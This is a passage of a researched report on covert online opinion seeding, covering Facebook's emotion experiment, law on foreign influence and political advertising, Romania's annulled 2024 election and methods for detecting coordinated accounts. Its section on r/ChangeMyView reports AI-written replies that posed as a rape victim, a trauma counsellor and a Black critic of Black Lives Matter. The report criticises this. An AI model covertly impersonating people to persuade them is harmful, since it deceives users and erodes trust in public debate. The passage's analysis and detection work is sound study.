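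Schroeder and colleagues consider a more active defence, in which AI agents reply to covert campaigns under a label that names their source. The agents could post accurate information and warn the communities that a campaign has targeted. Some evidence that such replies can work comes from a 2024 study in *Science*, in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The journal has since flagged problems in the paper, but Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers' reanalysis matches the original in direction, significance and size. However, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that AI can also increase such belief.

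Two experiments suggest that people don't dismiss whatever an AI tells them, so an open label may not be a serious handicap. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment that told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human. The researchers slowed the replies to make this deception convincing. The conversations worked even with the AI label, though the label was not the reason they worked. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* that an AI label barely changed readers' ratings in a German experiment on nutrition advice. But only about 42% of those who saw the labelled text recalled any mention of a source, so the label did little to inform readers.

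Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most perilous of the defences they discuss, because a government could use it to suppress dissent or promote incumbents. They also point out that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information. They would therefore allow defensive agents only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign, and a clear watermark on every message. They would also limit the agents to countering detected and verified manipulation, and have them post sparingly to avoid drowning out human voices.

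These conditions are sensible, but they don't fit Schroeder and colleagues' proposal to let agents "inoculate" communities before a campaign takes hold, when there is no verified manipulation yet. An incumbent would have the most freedom to choose the subject at that stage. Labels don't help much here either. If a ruling party mistook a real protest for a coordinated campaign and answered it with thousands of honestly labelled messages, nobody would be deceived about the source, but the protesters would still be up against the state's resources. Only oversight that the government does not control could stop this.

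### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 690,000 users, according to Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users, Faces Blowback*. Software counted emotional words, then hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, and people who saw fewer positive posts did the opposite.

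Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in the journal *PNAS* in June 2014. Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment?* quotes their argument that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* summarises the two main objections, that users had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review.

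The journal soon printed an "expression of concern". Its editor said that consent and a chance to opt out are usually best practice under the Common Rule, the US rules for research on people, but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it (Live Science, *Journal Addresses Uproar Over Facebook Emotion Study*). Facebook and the lead author apologised. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) found from the apologies that the backlash had surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

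A defender can fairly warn that punishing a company for an experiment it published will teach companies to keep their experiments secret. A defender can also reply that Facebook changes its ranking all the time without asking anyone, but ordinary ranking lacks meaningful consent too, so it is a poor standard. And in this case the researchers hid cheerful posts to see whether people's moods would fall. A smaller group of volunteers would have made a tiny effect harder to detect, but that alone doesn't justify using people who had not volunteered.

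### AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum of nearly four million members who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich, who have remained anonymous, secretly entered AI-written replies. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of early results, explains the design. The software assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In one, the models saw only the post. In another, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. In the last, the researchers used a model trained on replies that had won deltas. The software wrote 16 candidate replies, another model picked the best, and an account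 posted it after a random delay.

| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on winning replies | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The large gap between AI and people is a weaker finding than it looks. The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since disappeared from the forum. The human baseline includes every direct reply, even hasty ones, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. Profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the design, made no detectable difference.

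The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team wrote that they would have refused permission, since the forum bans undisclosed AI. They listed AI accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had said that one of them checked every comment to make sure nothing harmful or unethical was posted. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity or experience.

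The researchers defended the study on the grounds that the subject was important, that disclosure would have made the work impossible, and that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views. The last argument is the strongest, because the posters did want somebody to argue with them, but they expected a person. A reader who sees a comment from an apparently Black critic of Black Lives Matter takes it as slight evidence of what Black people think, and these comments were not evidence of that. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still do its job if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

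An ethics committee reviewed the study. Ho (2025) reports that it was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization, so the researchers had a good end in mind. The moderators say that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without going back to it. The university formally warned the study's leader but called the risks minimal, and said that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their value. Reddit's chief lawyer announced "formal legal demands", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish, and the committee promised to review such work more strictly and to consult communities first.

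### When may researchers skip consent?

Sen and colleagues list the conditions under which a US ethics board may waive consent. The risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and, where appropriate, researchers must inform people afterwards. These rules don't bind a Swiss university, but they are a useful test of the Reddit study. It does badly on rights, because the researchers profiled people and lied to them in a forum whose rules promised otherwise. It also does badly on the need for a waiver, because other researchers have studied AI persuasion with consent.

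| Study | What participants knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | The terms of service | That an experiment was hiding posts |
| Zurich team on Reddit, 2024–25 | The forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI | That some replies came from AI |
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* | That they might meet persuasive information | When someone was trying to persuade them |
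| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against debaters | That they were in a study | Whether their partner was human |
| *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* | That they were talking to an AI, and that information might be inaccurate | Which claims were false |

The eight-week experiment, from November 2026, comes closest to replacing the Reddit study. Its team warned participants at the start and used a system that flagged unsafe exchanges immediately. Asking for consent can distort the results, since people who expect persuasion may resist it, and this could be part of the reason the experiment found little effect. But a forum could agree in advance to host studies without knowing when they would happen, which would keep most of the surprise.

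Researchers still have duties to participants who consent. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which merely asking people whether they agreed with conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the question offered an ordinary explanation as an alternative. In the conspiracy study in the table, everyone the AI had pushed towards a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving.

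Individual consent also can't cover harm to a forum as a whole. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that ethics rules may need to require consultation with communities and forbid researchers to impersonate people in places meant for debate. The moderators wanted the Reddit results to stay unpublished so that nobody would benefit from breaking the rules. That deterrent is only partial, because copies of the summary remain online. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that ignoring the comments would not reduce the danger. Their analysis of the released archive does not give the original team a publication.

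### Should seeding methods be public?

Publishing a method for steering opinion deceives nobody by itself, but somebody may use the method to deceive. Hegselmann and colleagues raise this concern about their own work on the campaign problem, asking whether their "control terminology" is a "tell-tale language". They answer that their campaigner can only state opinions in public, and that campaigns can inform people as well as mislead them. A health agency trying to raise measles vaccination must decide which sceptics to approach, in what order and with what arguments, so it faces the same mathematical problem as a propagandist. "Control" is the usual word in that branch of mathematics, which is neutral about ends. They admit that their campaigner ignores the truth, but note that a campaigner required to make nearly sincere statements would still have a campaign to optimise. Finally, professional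 disinformation agencies already exist, keep their expertise secret and probably learn, so the public needs to know what they can do.

The point about vocabulary is convincing, but it addresses the least serious part of the charge. It is also little reassurance that the campaigner only states opinions, because everyone in the model takes those statements as sincere. The argument about public knowledge matters most, and its strength depends on whether propagandists or defenders gain more from a given publication. A propagandist would learn little of practical use from a model of eleven imaginary voters whose exact opinions the campaigner already knows. Research on sowing discord is more practical, but it also shows defenders which networks are fragile and which remedies help.

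Publishing ready-to-run software, or a list of the real users who would be easiest to influence, changes the balance between helping defenders and helping attackers. An attacker could use either immediately, whereas defenders could learn most of what they need from the general result, and the platform could receive the details privately. Hegselmann and colleagues offer no evidence that publication has so far helped defenders more than attackers. Such evidence would be hard to collect, since successful propagandists don't disclose the research they used.

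## What does the law require of states, advertisers and platforms?

A party in the EU breaks the law if it secretly pays an influencer to praise its candidate, but in a US federal election no rule requires the influencer to disclose the payment. Neither system forbids the praise itself. Democracies rarely stop people from trying to change one another's minds, so their laws mostly cover who pays, who must be named, whether a foreign government is involved, and how large platforms manage the risk.

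### Foreign states and the people who work for them

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 allows people to speak for a foreign government as long as they disclose it. With some exemptions, anyone who does political or publicity work in the United States under foreign direction must register with the Justice Department, report the payments and label the material. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison.

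In the Tenet Media case, prosecutors charged the two RT employees with conspiring to break this law and to launder money. Neither was in custody. If the commentators were deceived about where the money came from, they could hardly have broken the law wilfully. Viewers learned from the case who had paid, but only after the videos had come out.

In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and to rely otherwise on civil enforcement. The same memorandum disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, had closed in December 2024 when Congress did not renew its authority, and the department shut the successor office in April 2025. That August, the director of national intelligence announced cuts to the Foreign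 Malign Influence Center. Officials defended the closures by arguing that such offices had begun policing what Americans say. The Act remains in force, but fewer officials are looking for violations, and companies, academics and journalists uncovered most of the 2026 campaigns described earlier.

Britain, by contrast, created an offence of foreign interference in its National Security Act 2023, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The offence covers anyone who uses coercion, crime or misrepresentation on behalf of a foreign power to manipulate, for example, how people take part in politics. Misrepresentation includes lying about one's identity, and a true statement can count if its presentation is misleading. A Londoner who poses as nurses on 20 accounts for a foreign intelligence service may therefore be guilty even if every figure she posts about hospital waiting lists is correct.

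Since July 2025, Britain has also required people who try to influence its politics at a foreign power's direction to sign a register within 28 days. For Russia and Iran, the duty covers almost any activity that those states direct.

The EU relies more on sanctions. In March 2022 it banned the broadcasting of RT and Sputnik, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban that July. Since October 2024 the member states' governments have also been able to freeze the assets of people they hold responsible for Russian information manipulation, bar them from entry, and forbid anyone in the EU to pay them. In December 2025 they imposed these sanctions on Jacques Baud, a former Swiss colonel who lived in Brussels and commented on the war in Ukraine. Unlike criminal punishment, sanctions don't require a conviction, and the person may challenge them in court only after they take effect.

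### Romania's annulled election

Romania annulled a presidential election in 2024 in response to an online campaign. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November with 22.94%, or more than two million votes, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified notes from the security services. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative. Officials stopped the voting that had already begun abroad.

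The declassified notes alleged a large hidden campaign. VSquare, an investigative journalism outlet, reports that the notes described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became much more active two weeks before the vote, each with its own internet address so that they would not look like a botnet. Another 797 accounts, created in 2016, had been almost inactive until 11 November. The files also mentioned $381,000 in payments, although Georgescu had declared that he spent nothing. According to the Romanian Intelligence Service (2024), well-known TikTok personalities promoted him openly or through posts that looked neutral but carried tags associated with him, and some deliberately omitted the label for paid advertising.

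According to Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process*, the court's reasons mostly concerned fairness between candidates. The court found that one candidate had gained from unlabelled election material, undeclared money and the misuse of platforms' algorithms, which misinformed voters and distorted their choice. The decision did not explicitly mention foreign interference.

The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs had identified about 130 TikTok accounts whose videos followed a set script about the qualities a president should have, most of them not marked as paid. Journalists at Snoop.ro then reported that the centre-right National Liberal Party had paid for this campaign, although it had its own candidate. An agency, Kensington Communication, picked the influencers for the party (Kroet, 2024, *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*). According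 to bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*, the hashtag changed on the booking platform from "balance and seriousness" to "balance and verticality", Georgescu's supporters adopted the new one, and the videos drew 2.4 million views. The agency denies promoting him and says the change was made without its involvement (Spotmedia.ro's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*). On this account, the influencers were paid to seed a message so vague that a rival could benefit from it, and viewers could not tell who had paid.

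The evidence for the fake accounts is firmer. TikTok reported that in December 2024 a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, had tried to promote Georgescu and the far-right party AUR with mass comments, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, found that thousands of accounts had artificially increased the use of keywords linked to Georgescu, so that TikTok's algorithm put the posts into users' feeds (Radio Romania International's *French report on digital interference*).

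The case for Russian responsibility came later and remains less complete. In September 2025, the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said investigators had identified four companies with clear links to Russia that targeted Romanians during the campaign. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reports that their themes, which ranged from nostalgia to alternative medicine, dated back to 2022. Florența said this activity coincided with Georgescu's sudden prominence online. This evidence makes a Russian contribution likely, but it doesn't establish that Russia ran his campaign.

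Nobody has shown how many votes any of this changed. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) counted 1.4 billion views for Georgescu's top dozen hashtags, or about 70 for every resident of Romania, so the total must include many repeat, foreign or automated views. The court did not compare the possible effect with the margins between candidates, but they show how large an effect would have mattered. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, Marcel Ciolacu. If his hidden promotion won him fewer votes than that, he would have reached the run-off without it, unless those votes came from Ciolacu. But Elena Lasconi beat Ciolacu to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes, so even a tiny effect could have decided who faced Georgescu.

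The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set out standards for annulling elections in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), but declined to judge the Romanian facts. A court need not prove that irregularities changed the result, which would be too demanding, but it does need clearly established facts and genuine, objective doubt about the result. If it acts on its own initiative, it must explain its evidence and why it is convinced. The commission found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment, but treated breaches of funding and transparency rules separately. By these standards, the Romanian court's best ground was the undeclared money, and the main weakness of its ruling was that it did not discuss the likely effect of the irregularities. Romania Insider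 judged in *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* that the ruling had breached most of the commission's principles.

Romania held a new election in May 2025, and the authorities barred Georgescu from standing. George Simion, AUR's leader, took over much of his support but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. The European Court of Human Rights declared Georgescu's complaint inadmissible, partly because the Convention's right to free elections covers elections to legislatures, not to the Romanian presidency.

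Călin Georgescu's criminal trial opened on 9 September 2026 and is mostly about what he allegedly did after the annulment. Prosecutors say he and a mercenary leader, Horațiu Potra, discussed using people with military training to turn protests violent, according to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026). He is also charged with spreading false information. The annulment is still contested in Romania. On the ruling's second anniversary, Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called it a black mark in the court's history (Novacovici and Hera (2026), in *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*).

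### Political advertisers and paid influencers

Unlike an annulment, a label on a paid post can reach voters before they vote. EU Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires a political advertisement to carry a label and give access to the sponsor's name, the amount paid, the election it concerns and whether the advertiser used targeting. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such advertising in the three months before a vote. Fines can reach 6% of annual income or turnover.

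The regulation also restricts microtargeting. Online, an advertiser may use only personal data that it collected directly from the person, and only if she has separately agreed to its use for political advertising. It may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion, health or political views. A party could target renters who gave it their details and consented, but not people whose browsing suggests they are anxious about rent. These rules protect privacy but probably do less to limit persuasion, since in the experiments personal data added little to a message's effect.

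Google stopped accepting political advertising in the EU before the regulation took effect, citing legal uncertainty. Meta followed in October 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. As a result, voters have fewer labelled advertisements to look up in a public archive. The change also favours politicians who already have a large following, because newcomers can no longer buy attention on the biggest platforms. Money may move to influencers. TikTok already banned political advertising in 2024, but Romanian campaigns paid influencers through an outside booking service.

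The regulation covers those influencers, because a post published for payment and designed to influence a vote is political advertising even if it looks like a personal opinion. The payment is hard to prove, however, because a platform that never handled the money can't see it.

Federal disclosure rules in the United States are stricter for paid product endorsements than for paid political ones. The Federal Trade Commission expects creators to disclose clearly when a company pays them to praise a product, but its rules cover commerce, not elections. The Federal Election Commission requires disclaimers on advertisements that a campaign pays to place on someone else's website, but when it revised its internet rules in 2022 and 2023, it did not extend this requirement to influencers paid to post on their own accounts. Campaigns must report what they spend, but a payment made through an agency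 may appear only under the agency's name. Some states, including Texas, have their own rules.

Britain requires anyone who publishes paid political material online to include an "imprint", a line that names the promoter. Since November 2023, parties and candidates have also had to include one in much of their unpaid election material.

### What the EU requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the main EU law on online platforms, has special rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must make a yearly assessment of the risks they create, including those to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, offer a feed that is not based on profiling, and keep a searchable archive of advertisements. The European Commission alone enforces the duties on systemic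 risk, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains.

One provision also gives researchers a right to data that is already public. Another, in operation since October 2025, lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. The voting experiments on Facebook depended on the company's voluntary cooperation, and this second provision could in principle let outsiders test a ranking system without it.

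By November 2026, the European Commission's enforcement table listed fines against three companies, none for distorting public debate: X (€120 million) and the shopping sites Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million).

The European Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to impersonation, that its advertising archive was not transparent enough, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data (Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). These findings matter for seeding because a badge that anyone can buy makes a planted account look more credible, and outsiders without data have trouble finding the account. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to open its archive, give eligible researchers free access and stop forbidding them to collect public data automatically, although the board of national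 regulators had judged the plan insufficient (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan.

Romania produced the most direct test of the duty to protect elections. The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data on 5 December 2024 and opened proceedings 12 days later. It is examining TikTok's policies on paid political content and whether the company managed the risk of coordinated manipulation of its recommender (DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*). In January 2026 the Commission was still gathering evidence, and its November table lists no fines against TikTok. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the pace unacceptably slow. TikTok has changed how it detects and labels political accounts, which suggests an open case can have some effect without a decision.

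Enforcement has instead centred on children's safety and addictive design, according to Sarah K (2026) in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. This may be because harm to children is easier to document than harm to public debate. The Commission's November 2026 finding against TikTok concerned a "rabbit hole effect" that may expose vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the finding "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

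In January 2026 the Commission also opened an investigation into X's recommender systems and its chatbot, Grok, which could eventually test whether an owner may quietly favour some voices. In August it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). OpenAI will then have to assess, for instance, the risk that ChatGPT repeats a planted falsehood before an election, as Google's and Microsoft's tools did in Texas.

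### Ranking as speech in the United States

The US Constitution limits how far American lawmakers could copy the DSA. In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts, partly because legislators believed that the platforms suppressed conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression, much like a newspaper editor, when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

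The majority in *Moody* left open whether the same First Amendment protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave. An owner who deliberately boosts a view is ethically more to blame than engineers whose system favors one by accident, but under *Moody* the owner's choice has the stronger claim to protection because it looks more like editing.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the American service or see it banned. The government argued that China could obtain data on 170 million American users and could secretly alter what they saw. A federal appeals court accepted both arguments. The Supreme Court upheld the law on the data argument alone, so it has never decided whether the fear of a foreign government secretly altering what users see is enough to justify such a law. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that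 the Court was right not to endorse the argument about manipulated content. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American service, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

### The EU's rules on AI

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban took effect in February 2025 and covers a technique only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. AI accounts that make an unpopular tax look popular may well deceive people, but a prosecutor would struggle to show significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, to any reader.

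The transparency duties require less proof. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and to mark generated content in a form that software can detect. Publishers of deepfakes must disclose them. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An influence operation with a named front organisation and a human editor could try to use that exception. The EU's 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the ban on manipulation, but it gave generators already on the market a few extra months to add the marking.

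These rules will mostly affect companies and open campaigns that intend to obey the law. A covert operator who runs a downloaded model on his own computer can remove the marking and ignore the disclosure rule, although he can be charged with one more offence if investigators catch him.

### What the rules miss

| Campaign | United States (federal law) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state secretly pays commentators | Knowing agents must register; few criminal cases since 2025 | Label required; foreign sponsors barred before a vote; sanctions possible |
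| A party secretly pays influencers | No duty on the influencer to disclose | Label and sponsor's name required |
| A domestic group runs fake accounts without paying anyone | No general ban | May count as political advertising near a vote; very large platforms must manage the risk |
| A party asks 200 real supporters to post | No duty to disclose the request | Personal opinions are exempt; an organised request is a grey area |
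| An owner boosts his own posts | Probably protected as editing | Platform must assess and reduce risks to elections |

The rules are strongest against foreign governments and weakest against domestic campaigns that pay nobody, although fake accounts run from a reader's own capital are just as misleading as those run from Moscow.

Unpaid supporters are the hardest group to regulate fairly. DFRLab's researchers note that the Telegram groups in which Georgescu's supporters coordinated were not inherently illegal, and any party's volunteers do something similar. EPDE's *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025), from a network of European election observers, warns that not everyone who writes about a candidate should count as a political actor, though those who do may still post if the post carries a label. A workable rule might put the duty on the organiser, so that a party that asks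 200 people to post would have to publish the request and the supporters would not have to do anything.

The law also deals poorly with harm spread across a whole population, because courts usually require a plaintiff who can show what she lost. If a campaign shifted a million people's opinions by a tenth of a point each, no voter could prove that she was affected, and the loser of a close election could not prove that he would otherwise have won. Romania's court avoided this problem by treating the harm as one to the election itself, but its only available remedy was to cancel every vote, including those of people who had never opened TikTok. The DSA is a better fit because it recognises harm to public debate without requiring a victim and has milder remedies, but its usefulness depends on the Commission finishing a case.

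### The free-speech objection

Critics argue that such laws give governments power over the speech that most needs protection from the state, because a government that defines manipulation can apply the term to its opponents. Their usual example is Russia's "foreign agent" law, which forces the government's critics to label themselves as such. They also fear that platforms will remove lawful posts to avoid large fines. American officials have called the DSA censorship. In December 2025, after the X fine, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

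The most common reply is that people who must reveal a sponsor can still make any argument they want. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, the duty to disclose who had paid. The X decision is consistent with this reply, because the Commission penalised X for a misleading badge, an inadequate advertising archive and restricted access to data, and did not order it to remove any opinion. The fear that platforms will remove too much is harder to dismiss, because "risks to public debate" is vague and each platform decides privately how to reduce them.

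Disclosure rules can silence people, however, when their names would put them in danger. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous leaflets in the case of a woman who had distributed some against a school tax. The views were her own, and nobody had paid her. A rule that covers only payments and organised campaigns would not affect her, and neither would one that lets a dissident use one pseudonym but not 20.

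Foreign governments have a weak claim to secretly influence another country's elections, but that country's citizens have a right to hear what those governments say. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. That reasoning counts against banning RT's broadcasts, because viewers can see who is behind them. It counts much less against a law on hidden funding, because Tenet Media's viewers didn't know about its Russian funding and so had no chance to decide whether they wanted to hear from the Russian government.

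The objection is therefore strongest against the harshest measures. Sanctions on a commentator punish speech before any trial. Romania's annulment took away a choice that voters had already made, and within weeks some of the evidence behind it pointed to another party. Using the same evidence to label the videos in early November might have done more good and restricted people's freedom much less.

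## Can covert seeding be detected and made harder?

Romanian officials could not have labelled the hidden campaign videos of November 2024 in time unless someone had already traced them. To find planted accounts, investigators look for accounts that act together or share suppliers, and for payments. Reading the posts is seldom enough, because a sincere supporter may write the same sentence as a planted account.

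### Acting together more often than chance allows

Lists of friends and followers often miss a covert network, so researchers look for accounts that behave alike, as *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) explains. They connect accounts that repeatedly share the same links, hashtags or posts, then examine the groups with the strongest connections.

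Two accounts can share some of the same links by chance. Suppose 100 news links circulate one day, and two accounts each share ten of them, picked at random. They will have one link in common on average, and six or more only about once in 31,000 tries, so an overlap of six suggests something other than chance. But two busy accounts that each share 80 of the 100 links must have at least 60 in common, whether or not they coordinate.

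Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a test in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. They measure how similar two accounts' posts are, giving more weight to items that few people share. They then simulate pairs of accounts that are just as active but pick items at random, with popular items more likely to come up, and count how many are at least as similar as the real pair. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the simulated pairs reached that similarity for the quieter pair, but more than 90% did for the busier pair.

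The researchers combined this evidence across retweets, hashtags and links, ranked accounts by suspicion, and compared the rankings with nine operations that a platform had already identified. On average, an account from an operation ranked above a genuine one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method was almost perfect on a Venezuelan operation and the Cuban one, but on one Iranian operation it usually ranked the genuine accounts as more suspicious. It could score only about half of the operations' accounts, because the rest had left too little data.

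Rare coincidences also become common when there are enough pairs. Among 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs, so a one-in-31,000 coincidence would occur about 1,600 times by chance. Researchers therefore set strict thresholds and check what remains by hand. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept only the highest 0.001% of similarity scores, which left 542 of 49,333 accounts in 11 groups, and then examined each group. A person has to do this check because supporters of the same cause share the same links without anybody organising them. Silva and colleagues' simulation doesn't capture this, because its accounts have no interests in common.

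### Suppliers and payments

Evidence of coordination does not show who is running an operation. Meta connected Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian campaign it tracks, to another Russian operation partly because both had hired the same contractor and sent readers through similar chains of web addresses. Meta also publishes the web domains and other technical traces it finds so that other companies can search their own systems for them.

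A shared supplier is weaker evidence of a link between campaigns than it seems, though, because influence work has become a trade, and campaigns with nothing else in common may get their accounts from the same farm. The Israeli network for hire probably served several unrelated clients. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to use later.

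Payments lead more directly to a sponsor. Meta can see who bought an advertisement and in which currency, but usually only prosecutors can get bank records like those in the Tenet Media case.

Operators occasionally document their own campaigns. The Russians who used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors helped get themselves caught, the researcher Darren Linvill told NPR. Such reports still need checking. In one, operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a divisive nationalist leader. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place, but the operatives also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

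### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to covert campaigns. Its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 genuine accounts. It therefore flags 950 covert accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, so about 91% of the flagged accounts belong to genuine users.

The result depends mostly on how rare the target is. Meta estimates that about 4% of its monthly active users are false accounts (cited in Porcelli 2026, *Clear Human Web*). If 40,000 of the platform's million accounts were fake and it wanted to find them all, the same detector would flag 38,000 fakes and 9,600 genuine accounts, so only about 20% of the flagged accounts would be genuine. But many fake accounts exist for fraud or advertising, so a search for political seeds is closer to the first case.

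A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also catches 95% of planted accounts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, both checks will flag about 900 planted accounts and 100 genuine ones. This is why it helps to combine evidence about behaviour with evidence about infrastructure or payments. A second check adds much less if genuine users' shared enthusiasm misleads both.

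Tuning a detector to catch more planted accounts usually makes it flag more genuine ones. *MAG-Bot* (2026), which describes a detector built from several language models, reports that catching more bots also meant more false alarms about institutional accounts and people who post on a narrow range of subjects. Ordinary moderation also makes mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimated that about one in ten of the company's content removals was wrong, though that figure covers all its rules, not just those on covert campaigns.

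### What platforms and AI companies remove

Meta bans what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which networks of accounts work together to mislead people using false identities. The company says it applies the rule to deceptive behaviour regardless of the opinions expressed, in both domestic and foreign campaigns. It removes the whole network, including its Pages and advertisements, and then watches for attempts to return. The rule does not cover real supporters who post on request under their own names.

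Since 2017, Meta has reported networks from 81 countries, including 53 from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. Meta says in its August 2026 report that behavioural and technical signals still expose operations that use AI, since better writing does not hide how accounts are run. This evidence covers only the networks Meta caught, and nobody outside the company can estimate how many it missed.

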